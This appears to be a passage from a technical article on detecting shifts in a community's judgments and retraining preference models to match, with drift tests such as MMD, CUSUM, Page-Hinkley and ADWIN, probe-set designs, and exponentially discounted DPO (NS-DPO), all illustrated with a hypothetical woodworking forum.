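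Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was hard. Some may have reconsidered, while others were probably tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues point out that a researcher can't tell these reasons apart by looking at a record of choices, even one that covers several sessions.

They also trained a separate preference model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of four tests, errors for the 153 least consistent participants rose with the number of questions since training. The increase was smaller for everyone else. The study covers only days, so it provides little evidence about norms that change over years. But it suggests that some disagreement between old and new votes is normal. If woodworkers changed 10% of their votes when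 asked again the following week, 10% disagreement with votes from ten years ago would not be evidence of a new norm.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers a longer period. It analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". The votes were all on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed.

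For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among people who stayed for at least a month, the share of these votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so new voters with higher standards can't explain the whole rise. Newcomers also had higher standards the later they arrived, with their first vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month.

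People's preferences between models changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. It had fallen by as much as 9 points during 2023, but that estimate rests on few votes and a small set of early models. If a forum behaved like the Arena in 2024, a reward model trained on preference pairs could stay accurate while a model that predicts whether moderators will remove a post became too lenient. The woodworkers, however, reversed their preference between two answers.

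Voters' standards rose, but the share of "both are bad" votes across the site, including votes on new models, barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Improvements in the models had roughly offset the stricter voting. A developer who monitored only the acceptance rate would have missed the change in standards.

This study comes closer than the others to isolating judgment shift, but visitors wrote new prompts each time instead of judging the same answers twice, and they may have started asking harder questions. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the trend barely changed, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30 points a month. But the voting records don't include the text of the prompts, so difficulty that the labels missed could account for some of the rise. The records also identify voters by network address,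 which several people can share.

### A test that could separate the causes

Researchers who study changing judgments sometimes have to simulate them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which examines systems that pass difficult cases to human experts, cites evidence that judgments of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. Its own test on hate speech used simulated experts whose accuracy changed according to a formula.

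A forum could get real data by asking members from different periods to judge both old and new posts. The woodworking forum's owner would train a model on votes from the early years and hold back some posts from that time. Current members would then judge those old posts together with a sample of recent ones. The owner would measure how often the model agreed with each set of judgments, as in this invented example:

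| | Votes from the early years | Judgments by current members |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old posts | 80% | 68% |
| New posts | Not possible | 60% |

A time-ordered split would show only that accuracy fell from 80% to 60%. Here, 12 points of that fall come from a change in judgment, since the old posts are the same in both columns. The other 8 points come from changes in what people post, since the judges are the same in both rows of the second column.

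The owner could then divide the 12 points further by comparing veterans, who voted in the early years, with newcomers, who joined later. Suppose veterans make up a third of the judges, and the model agrees with 76% of their current judgments of old posts and 64% of the newcomers', for an average of 68%. Agreement with the veterans would have stayed at 80% if they still held their old opinions, so the 4-point drop means they have changed their minds a little. Most of the 12-point fall comes from newcomers with different standards.

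Several precautions would make the result more reliable:

- Judges shouldn't see old scores or dates, since both could influence them.
- Some posts should appear twice, a week or so apart, to measure how often people change their answers without any change in norms.
- Current members should also judge some recent posts that already have ordinary votes. Any difference between the two would show how much the survey setting affects the answers, because the early votes came from a live site with visible scores.
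- The sample should be large enough. With 500 old posts, each agreement rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall of 12 points but not one of 2.

One cell of the table has to stay empty because veterans can't reliably say what they would have thought ten years ago of newer kinds of posts, such as those about laser cutters. The 12 points therefore measure only how judgments changed for the kinds of posts that existed in the early years. Standards may have changed more, or less, for newer kinds.

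## Detecting that a community's norms have moved

A forum's owner can find out whether standards have changed by asking current members to judge old posts, but doing this every week takes too much of their time. Quicker checks can suggest when it is worth asking. Some use only the text of new posts, while others need fresh votes or removals.

### Comparing old posts with new ones

A two-sample test takes a batch of posts from the training period and a recent batch, and estimates whether both could have come from the same distribution. One common test for embeddings uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives a formula for monitoring embeddings this way, which in words is

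MMD² = average closeness among recent posts + average closeness among old posts − 2 × average closeness between recent and old posts

The closeness of two embeddings u and v is

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for distant ones. The paper sets σ² to the median squared distance between posts in a pooled sample. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) explains that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal, provided the closeness function meets a technical condition. The one above does.

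Two random batches from the same distribution will still differ a little, so the owner needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the labels "old" and "recent" many times and recalculating MMD each time. If the MMD with the original labels is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the test flags a possible shift.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old posts from new ones. If it does clearly better than guessing on posts held back from training, the two periods differ. The owner can then read the posts that the classifier most confidently labels as new. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that such classifiers helped describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful, although two-sample tests on features from a pre-trained classifier detected shifts best.

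### Why these tests miss a judgment shift

Suppose half the replies on the woodworking forum are blunt and half are gentle, both last year and this year. Members accepted 80% of the blunt replies last year and accept 20% now. A test that uses only the posts gets the same kind of data as if members' views hadn't changed, so at the 5% significance level it has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm. More posts or better embeddings wouldn't help, because the test doesn't use the votes.

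MMD gives the same answer. If there are two kinds of post, with closeness 1 within each kind and c between them, and the share of one kind changes from p to q, the formula simplifies to

MMD² = 2(1 − c)(p − q)²

The share of blunt replies is still 50%, so MMD is zero.

Now suppose members' judgments stay the same but posts about laser cutters grow from none to 30% of the total. With c = 0.1, MMD² is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.162, and with a few hundred posts the test would almost certainly raise an alarm. The alarm wouldn't be evidence that a norm had changed, but it could still be useful, since the reply assistant has no old votes on laser cutters to go by.

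### Practical problems with text

Small batches can produce many false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of personal data, with five detectors that use only inputs. When nothing had changed, a popular measure that compares histograms raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the real changes, even when Singh gradually shifted the recorded ages by 20 years. The old-versus-new classifier detected that change on at most 46% of days.

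Singh changed only one of 14 columns, so the results may not carry over to text, where a new topic affects much of an embedding. The false-alarm counts are also surprisingly low. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but the reported averages for MMD never exceed 0.4. Singh attributes a substantial reduction in false alarms to a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for running many of them, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

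Text also violates the usual assumption that samples are independent. *ASK-NN* (2026), which proposes a nearest-neighbour test for text, notes this problem for embeddings of successive pieces of text within a sequence. Replies within a thread are probably not independent either. One argument about glue might produce forty similar replies, which a test would count as forty independent samples. The owner could shuffle whole threads in the permutation test instead of single replies.

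An update to the embedding model can cause a false alarm too. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, points out that deployed systems are typically built on the assumption that embeddings stay stable across such updates. To compare two periods fairly, the owner should re-embed all the posts with the same version of the model.

Computing time needn't be a problem. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) compared exact MMD with an approximation that needs much less computation, and both led to the same decision in all three scenarios tested on synthetic embeddings. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) saves time by measuring distances between small batches and applying a t-test, which avoids repeatedly shuffling the data. But a test that uses no labels can't detect a judgment shift, however fast it is.

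### Tracking disagreement between model and community

New votes can show that members have begun to judge replies differently. Each week, the woodworking forum's owner could have the reward model predict which reply in each of 100 new pairs would get more votes, then count the pairs in which members preferred the other reply. If members' standards move away from the old ones, that count should rise.

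Suppose members normally disagree with the model on 25% of pairs. With 100 pairs a week, chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a single reading of 30% is weak evidence that norms have moved, and several in a row would be stronger evidence.

The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this situation in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up the amounts by which observations exceed their normal level:

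S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − T − δ)

Here x_t is the disagreement in week t, T is its normal level, and δ is an allowance for changes too small to matter. The method raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold λ. S can't go below zero, since otherwise a run of weeks with unusually low disagreement could hide a later rise.

The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative for cases where the normal level isn't known. It replaces T with the running mean of all observations so far, including the current one:

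m_t = m_(t−1) + (x_t − m_(t−1)) / t

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m_t − δ)

The version in datadriftR (2025), a package for the programming language R, also multiplies the previous sum by a fading factor. It needs a minimum number of observations before it can raise an alarm, and it resets after each alarm.

The table below shows both methods run on invented data, without fading or a minimum wait. The normal level T is 25%, the allowance δ is 2 points and the threshold λ is 20 points. Members' standards change at the start of week 9.

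| Week | Disagreement (%) | CUSUM | Running mean (%) | Page-Hinkley |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 1 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 26.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 21 | 0 | 25.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 26 | 0 | 25.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 23 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 33 | 6 | 25.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 38 | 17 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| 11 | 31 | 21 (alarm) | 27.5 | 15.6 |
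| 12 | 36 | | 28.2 | 21.4 (alarm) |

In week 11, for example, CUSUM adds 31 − 25 − 2 = 4 to its previous total of 17 and crosses the threshold. Page-Hinkley takes a week longer because the new observations raise the mean it compares them with.

The difference is larger for gradual changes. If disagreement stayed at 25% for eight weeks and then rose by half a point a week, with no noise, CUSUM would raise an alarm after 13 weeks and Page-Hinkley after 17. But CUSUM depends on knowing the normal level. If members really disagreed with the model 27% of the time, the extra 2 points would use up the whole allowance, and CUSUM would raise a false alarm roughly every seven months.

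Removals can replace votes in this kind of monitoring, but they can come days after a comment is posted. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, collected 1.8 million Reddit comments and checked about a week after posting whether moderators had removed them. They rechecked another 452,000 comments more than two months after posting and found that the one-week check had caught about 93% of the removals. Most removals happened within three days. An owner who counted yesterday's surviving comments as accepted would therefore overestimate the forum's tolerance.

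### Faster alarms or fewer false ones

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. By a standard approximation for CUSUM, with 100 votes a week and a rise in disagreement from 25% to 35%, the trade looks like this:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---:|---|---|
| 10 points | About a year | Just under two weeks |
| 20 points | About nine years | About three weeks |

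Waiting the extra week or so seems worthwhile in this case. A forum with only 25 votes a week would have a harder choice, because its weekly figures would be twice as noisy. Even with the threshold at 20, it would get a false alarm about every five months.

Developers can't rely on a software package's default settings. CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, includes an example in which a series of random 0s and 1s switches to random numbers from 4 to 7 at position 999. The Page-Hinkley test quickly raises an alarm, at position 1,014, but it raises another at 1,685 although nothing has changed again. The default allowance of 0.005 is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in those numbers, so chance differences can build up. The default threshold is 50 in CapyMOA and 20 in Menelaus, another Python library, and neither was chosen with forum votes in mind.

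Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a method called ADWIN that doesn't require the user to guess how fast things change. It keeps a window of recent results and considers different ways to cut it into an older and a newer part. In its basic form, it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/a) / 2 )

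where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and a limits the rate of false alarms. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so it also shows roughly how far back the results still agree with current ones.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives, but with these guarantees ADWIN is slow to detect changes in small communities. With the false-positive limit set at 5%, a rise in disagreement from 25% to 35% would exceed ADWIN's threshold, ε, only after about 1,200 votes on each side of the change. The woodworking forum would need twelve weeks to collect that many new votes, while CUSUM would detect the change in about three. Detectors have improved since 2007, but Tosi and Theobald write in *OPTWIN* that even the best ones still have high false-positive rates.

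None of these methods identifies the cause of a rise in disagreement. Disagreement would rise if norms had moved, but also if the model did badly on laser cutters or if different members voted, so an alarm is a reason to collect better evidence before retraining.

### Asking members to judge the same posts again

Because a probe set is the fixed set of posts described earlier, changes in what people post can't explain disagreement about it. *HorizonBench* (2026), which studies how AI systems can keep up with users' changing preferences, collected similar data from individuals. Participants rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and predicted their own ratings at later two-week intervals. A forum could collect its members' judgments of replies in much the same way.

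Suppose the reward model is known to have agreed with 75% of members' judgments of the probe posts, and the owner wants to detect a fall to 65%. The number of judgments needed is about

n = ( 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35) )² / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 156

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if agreement hadn't changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

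A forum could collect 156 judgments quite easily, but the number grows quickly under less favourable conditions:

- To detect a fall to 70% instead of 65%, the owner would need about 610 judgments.
- If the owner had only estimated the 75% from an earlier round, each round would need about 330.
- If the owner ran the test every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. Dividing the 5% by twelve fixes this but raises the number to about 270 a month.
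- If each member judged 20 posts, the judgments wouldn't be independent, because some members are harsher than others. With a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same member, the owner would need about 305.

Preference pairs on which members are nearly evenly split need even more judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people compare language models, estimates that a split of about 54 to 46 takes on the order of 1,000 judgments to detect with 90% probability. A norm that reverses must pass through a near-even split, so the owner may know that members no longer clearly prefer blunt replies long before knowing whether they prefer gentle ones.

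Changes in the norm should be easier to detect if the probe set is filled with pairs that had lopsided votes in the past. But some of those votes were lopsided by chance and would be more even in a new round whether or not the norm had moved. The owner can avoid mistaking this for a change in the norm by using the probe set's first round as the baseline instead of the old votes.

The overall agreement rate can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose members turn against ten blunt replies that the model rates highly and start to like ten jokes that it also rates highly. The model loses ten agreements and gains ten, so the rate stays the same. Measuring agreement separately for each kind of reply would show both changes, although each kind would need a large enough sample.

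### Choosing judges and replacing old posts

If the owner pins an invitation to the front page, the members who respond will probably be those with time to spare or strong opinions about rudeness. A random sample of recent voters would better predict future votes. If the owner cares about everyone who reads the replies, the sample should also include members who rarely vote. The owner should recruit judges the same way each round, because a change in recruitment could look like a change in the norm.

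Members who judge the same posts several times may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Using new judges in each round would avoid this problem, but then the owner couldn't tell whether individuals had changed their minds. One compromise is to invite half the judges back and replace the other half with new ones. If the returning judges' answers stay the same while new judges from the same generation of members become stricter, the returning judges may be repeating answers they remember.

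Judges can also become less careful within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examines a dataset in which 2,571 paid workers labelled images, and identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their work. That is less than 1% of the workers, and blunt replies don't have correct labels as images do. Still, it would be sensible to keep sessions short and show each judge the posts in a different order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same posts.

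Probe posts get out of date as well. A reply that recommends a discontinued glue may get worse ratings because the advice is useless, even if nobody minds its tone. If the owner replaced the whole set, the new results couldn't be compared with earlier rounds. The owner could instead replace perhaps a fifth of the posts each year and have members judge the outgoing and incoming posts together once, which would connect the old results with the new ones. Changes would be harder to measure over ten years than over one, because few of the original posts would remain.

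### Watching the written rules

The owner of a forum can automatically save every edit to its rules page without taking any of members' time. Working from outside, Ye and colleagues collected the rules of 56 subreddits every one to two weeks for seven and a half months, and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of rules in an average week. At that rate, a forum with eight rules would see at most one edit about every three months.

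Many of the edits only added a full stop or capitalised a word, and Ye and colleagues assumed that these didn't affect moderation. A few edits changed what moderators would remove. Between 27 June and 4 July, r/antiwork, a subreddit critical of work, changed "No politicians, no CEOs" to "No politicians, no employers, no landlords, no cops", so a landlord's post that was previously acceptable could now break the rules.

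A program can filter out trivial edits to a forum's rules by ignoring changes in punctuation and capitalization. It shouldn't ignore short edits, since "Members may post advertisements" and "Members may not post advertisements" differ by one word. Someone who knows the forum should read each remaining edit and name a post that moderators would now treat differently. If they can't think of one, the edit probably doesn't matter to the model.

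Monitoring rules is harder for researchers who rely on public archives. Van Koevering and colleagues had to collect text from both the old sidebar, which moderators could edit freely, and the standard rules panel that Reddit introduced later. Someone who read only the sidebar might conclude that a community had abolished its rules when the moderators had just moved them to the panel. The researchers also split the text into rules at line breaks, numbers and full stops, so a moderator who added a full stop mid-sentence could seem to have written a new rule.

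The date of an edit can be uncertain too. Of the 5,225 communities that Leibmann and colleagues studied, only 2,316 had at least monthly snapshots, and these tended to be the popular ones. For a small community, an archive may date a change only to within six months. *AI Rules?* compared the rules of 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and in 2024. Researchers can use two snapshots to measure how far rules on AI-generated content had spread, but not to find the month in which a particular community adopted one.

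Because a written rule can lag behind the norm, the owner should treat a meaningful edit to the rule only as a reason to check removals made before and after it.

### Lasting changes, brief events and vote raids

An event that lasts only a few days can also raise an alarm. Suppose another website links to the woodworking forum, and 60 visitors vote against every blunt reply that the model rates highly. Added to the usual 100 votes, theirs raise that week's disagreement to 85 out of 160, or 53%. CUSUM jumps from 0 to 26 and raises an alarm immediately.

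The simplest check is for the owner to set the sum back to zero, keep the normal level at 25%, and watch the following weeks. If disagreement has settled at 35%, the sum should pass 20 again in about three weeks. If the visitors have left, it should stay close to zero. Page-Hinkley is less suitable here because resetting it discards the old mean, so 35% disagreement would soon become its normal level.

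Other evidence can provide an answer sooner. A raid usually concentrates on a few threads and comes from accounts that have never voted before. The owner could calculate disagreement for each thread and take the median, which two raided threads out of twenty would barely affect. Another option is to leave out accounts that first voted that week. However, genuine newcomers also have new accounts, and their votes count towards the norm if they stay, so it would be a mistake to exclude them permanently.

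For recurring events such as the November building contest, the right comparison is with the same time in earlier years.

It is harder to tell how long a sincere change of opinion will last. After a cruel reply badly hurts a member, everyone might reject bluntness for a month and then slowly return to old habits. A probe set would record the change accurately in the first week but couldn't predict whether it would last. HorizonBench asked participants which cues they used to judge whether changes in their preferences would last, and it linked some preferences to events they had planned. A forum's owner could likewise ask judges whether they expect to feel the same in three months, then repeat the probe then to check their predictions.

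Research on adapting to changed preferences offers limited help because much of it simulates the changes. *PEARL* (2026), for example, mostly tests its method by instantly reversing the preferences of some simulated users. In a more gradual test, the preferences of 75% of users shift over the first three rounds of training and then stay fixed. The paper excludes continuous change as unrealistic on the grounds that preferences settle after a transition. That may be true of one person who takes up a new hobby, but a community keeps gaining and losing members. On Chatbot Arena, voters' standards kept rising for more than a year.

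An owner who waits for opinion to settle before accepting that a norm has changed could therefore wait indefinitely. A more practical rule would be to accept a change once it has appeared in two or three probe rounds held at least a month apart, each with a different sample of established members. A raid would be unlikely to pass this test, and a slow change could pass it while still under way.

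## Retraining with more weight on recent judgments

Once the owner of the woodworking forum accepts that a norm has changed, they need to retrain the reply assistant and decide what to do with the old votes. Keeping all of them biases the assistant towards the old norm, but discarding them all may leave too few examples to learn from.

### How much history to keep

Suppose the forum gets four votes a month on whether a blunt or a gentle answer is better for questions like the one about the table leg. A year ago, the share of voters who preferred the blunt answer fell from 80% to 30%. The owner tries to estimate the current share from the most recent votes, using different cut-offs:

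| Months of votes used | Number of votes | Estimate on average | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 12 | 30% | 13 points |
| 12 | 48 | 30% | 7 points |
| 18 | 72 | 47% | 5 points |
| 24 | 96 | 55% | 4 points |

Estimates from three months of votes are right on average, but a single one could easily be 17% or 43%. The estimate from 24 months varies least, but it is the only one that gets the majority wrong. Twelve months is the best choice here because it includes every vote since the change and none from before it. But the owner would have to know when the norm changed to choose it, and a change detector gives only a rough date.

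The simplest policy is full retraining, in which the developer trains the model again on everything collected so far. This helps when the old examples are still correct and the model only lacks new ones. Fono and colleagues restored much of their Stack Exchange classifier's accuracy this way. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested classifiers that recognise code written by AI agents, and compared training on data from June 2025 alone with training on everything up to July 2026. On code changes from August 2026, training on the longer history raised the AUROC for Claude Code from 0.705 to 0.752 but brought no clear gain for Copilot.

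If members have reversed a judgment, full retraining only adds some new votes to the old ones. The opposite policy is to delete the history at intervals and start again. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) calls this inefficient because most of the losses occur just after each restart, when the learner knows almost nothing.

### Sliding windows and exponential discounting

Two methods fall between these extremes. A sliding window trains on the judgments from the last w time steps and ignores the rest. Exponential discounting keeps every judgment but multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of its age:

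weight = γ^age

With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. A step can be any fixed period, so the half-life is about three months if a step is a week and more than a year if it is a month.

Discounting also reduces the amount of data that the model effectively learns from. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which for a long record with equal numbers of judgments per step is

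(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.95, the effective window is (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) = 1.95 / 0.05 = 39 steps, so a discounted average of many years of votes has about as much random error as a plain average of the last 39 steps.

A window of 39 steps and a discount factor of 0.95 are equally noisy, so we can fairly compare how they respond to a change. If the woodworkers' preference fell suddenly from 80% to 30% and a step is a month, discounting would favour the gentle answer after about 18 months, the window after about 24 months, and pooled training after nine years. But after 39 months the window contains no votes from before the change, while discounting still gives those votes 13.5% of the weight, which puts its estimate at about 37% instead of 30%.

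If the norm moves steadily instead, the two methods lag equally, because the average age of the votes is 19 steps in both. With monthly steps, a share that falls by half a point a month would look about 9.5 points too high.

Most of the theory comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that both methods are nearly as good as possible in the worst case when rewards change abruptly. It also shows that a learner with the very low regret achievable when rewards are stable must do badly if they change, with regret growing almost in proportion to time. A learner that can adapt to change must therefore be somewhat less efficient when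 rewards are stable.

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that windows did slightly better than discounting in experiments, and that a window doesn't require storing older data. That could matter to a forum that deletes old voting records.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, worked out how long a window should be when the total amount of change is known. If the change over a given period is eight times as large, their formula makes the window a quarter as long, and the limit on regret only doubles. A learner that doesn't know the amount of change can use a standard window length, but then the limit grows almost in proportion to the change, and an increase from 1 to 8 on their scale multiplies it by 4.5. Nobody chose the old replies in a forum's archive in order to learn from the votes,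 as a learner in a bandit problem would, so these results are a better guide to whether the window should be longer or shorter than to its exact length.

### Non-stationary DPO

Son and colleagues apply exponential discounting to preference pairs in a method they call non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the score of a response depends on the time t:

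p(a preferred to b at time t) = sigmoid(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

Under this model, an early majority for the blunt answer and a later majority for the gentle one can both be correct. But the scores could change in any way from step to step, so there is no direct way to learn all of them. NS-DPO estimates only the scores at the current step T and treats older votes as weaker evidence about them.

The derivation then follows ordinary DPO. For pair i, with prompt q, preferred response a, rejected response b and a vote at step t_i, the loss is

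loss_i = −γ^(T − t_i − 1) log sigmoid( β log( π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q) ) − β log( π(b|q) / π_ref(b|q) ) )

The training loss multiplies each pair's DPO loss, as given earlier, by the discount and sums over all pairs. A vote from the most recent past step, T − 1, has a weight of 1, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Like ordinary DPO, NS-DPO gives more influence to pairs the model misorders, but it multiplies that influence by the discount. With γ = 0.95, the discount for a vote from 60 steps before the latest one is about 0.046, so even a pair the model gets badly wrong has less than a twentieth of the influence it would have if it were new.

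The formula for the ideal model also stays the same, except that the share of votes for the blunt answer becomes a discounted share, in which older votes count less. NS-DPO can therefore shorten the delay before an assistant changes its answers, but it can't extrapolate a trend. If members have become a little less tolerant every month, the method estimates an average of recent standards, which lags behind the current one.

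*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds time decay to preference training and describes itself as the first to do so, although Son and colleagues had published their method in 2024. The 2025 method applies the decay over the turns of a conversation, so that a user's latest request counts for more than an earlier one. It doesn't address votes that are years apart.

### What the theory guarantees

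Son and colleagues' proof covers simplified models, in which each response has d features and the model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of them. The weights at time t form a vector θ_t. For the woodworking forum, one feature might be bluntness, with a weight of 2 in the early years and −1 today.

The proof limits how far these weights can move in total:

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T

B_T is the variation budget. If only the weight on bluntness changes, moving from 2 to −1 uses 3 units of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over five years. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019) point out in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* that the advantage of such a budget is that it covers both slow and abrupt changes. It also counts every reversal, so a norm that swings by 3 units each November and back in December uses 6 units a year.

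The recommended discount factor is

γ = 1 − √( B_T / (dT) )

When norms change more, γ should be lower so that older judgments lose weight faster. It should be higher when the record is longer, because the same change is spread over more steps, or when there are more features, because the model has more to learn.

With that discount, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of the order of

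d × √B_T × n^(−1/4)

Regret is the expected reward of the best possible model at the current step minus that of the trained model, and n is the number of preference pairs. The error in the full bound consists mainly of a learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy votes, and a tracking error, which comes from using votes cast under older standards. Another factor depends on how well the starting model's responses cover those the best model would give. If the assistant's training pairs contained hardly any gentle replies, this factor would be large, and no choice of discount would fix it.

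For preferences that don't change, Son and colleagues cite bounds that shrink as n^(−1/2). Halving such a bound takes four times as many pairs. With n^(−1/4), halving takes 16 times as many, and reducing the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many instead of 100. They note that earlier work on stable preferences with randomly flipped labels also reached n^(−1/4), so allowing for change slows the bound's shrinkage about as much as allowing for that kind of noise. These are upper limits, and a particular model may do much better.

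The comparison also assumes that the variation budget stays fixed as votes accumulate. The proof requires a roughly constant number of pairs per step, so more pairs mean a longer history. If norms keep moving at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the bound grows in proportion to n^(1/4). A model can't learn a forum's current standards just by waiting for more votes if those standards never settle, so the forum needs more votes per month.

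The biggest practical problem is that Son and colleagues assume B_T is known. No forum knows how far its members' preferences have moved, and the owner is partly trying to find that out. It is also unclear how many features to assume for a real language model. If B_T is 3.14 and the record is about 100 steps long, the formula gives γ of about 0.94 with 8 features but 0.997 with 4,000, so votes from 100 steps ago would keep about three-quarters of their weight in the second case. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a discount than for choosing its value.

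### Experiments on simulated changes

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with 16 possible responses and 8 features. They generated 20 preference pairs for each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed fixed for the first 33 steps, rotated by a quarter turn over the next 33, and then stayed fixed. This rotation has a variation budget of about 3.14, which gives the 0.94 above.

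Accuracy was the share of new pairs, at step 101, that the model ordered correctly. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for every discount factor tested between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. DPO with a sliding window eventually matched NS-DPO when the window was 33 steps long, which was almost exactly the period since the weights had stopped changing. Longer windows included conflicting votes and did worse. A 10-step window ended up about as accurate as the 33-step one but took longer to train.

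This suggests that a discount needs less careful tuning than a window. But a discount factor of 0.5 leaves an effective sample of only three steps, or 60 pairs. Sixty pairs may be enough to estimate eight weights but would be far too few to train a language model.

The other experiments used a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and three sets of data with invented histories.

The first set used survey questions on global issues and the distribution of answers in different countries. Preferences shifted gradually over 100 steps from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The researchers kept only pairs of answers on which the two countries' preferences differed enough. NS-DPO, with γ = 0.95, scored above 60% on held-out questions, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Both figures are low, perhaps partly because the researchers drew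 each label at random from the survey probabilities. If 65% of people prefer one answer, even a perfect model will disagree with about 35% of the labels.

The researchers also tried ordinary DPO with the time step written into each prompt, which could in principle let a model learn how preferences depend on the date. This made no meaningful difference, possibly because the test step, 101, never appeared in training, so the model would have had to infer a trend from numbers in the text. This was a single test with a model released in 2023, so dates might still help a more capable one.

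The second set simulated a sudden change. The researchers used one existing reward model to label pairs before a change point and another to label pairs after it. They put the change at step 51, 66 or 81, and varied the share of pairs that the two models labeled differently from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO's accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of the methods without discounting when most labels conflicted and the change came late, but it did about as well as ordinary DPO when 70% or fewer conflicted.

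The weighting explains much of this result. When preferences change at step 81, only a fifth of the training pairs have new labels, but with γ = 0.95 those pairs get about 65% of the total weight, so the new preferences outweigh the old ones. When the change comes at step 51, the pairs with new labels get about 93%.

In the third set, labels before the change rewarded helpfulness and labels after it rewarded safety. NS-DPO's advantage again grew as the change point moved closer to the present. But the researchers set the discount using the change point, t_cp:

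γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_cp)

For changes at steps 51 and 81, this gives about 0.91 and 0.76. In both cases, a pair from just before the change gets less than 1% of the weight of a new one. The researchers knew when the labels had changed and chose a discount that gave almost no weight to anything earlier. A forum's owner with the same knowledge could delete the earlier votes instead.

NS-DPO also did better in a gradual version of this test, by over 10 points, although the result depended on the discount. The printed formula for this gradual change runs backwards in the middle third, moving steadily from safety to helpfulness and then jumping back to safety. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes a smooth change.

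The researchers simulated all of these changes. They chose the old and new preferences and when to switch between them, and they drew the prompts from the same distribution throughout. This isolates judgment shift, but on a real forum the topics, the voters and the number of votes would probably change at the same time. There seems to be no published test of NS-DPO on a community's own dated votes.

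Son and colleagues also found that NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when preferences hadn't changed, and they conclude that discounting won't hurt when it's unclear whether preferences have changed. That seems too strong, because discounting shrinks the effective sample. With 10,000 training pairs over 100 time steps, a discount of 0.95 leaves an effective sample of roughly 3,900 pairs. The same discount would leave a forum that has 500 pairs with an effective sample of fewer than 200.

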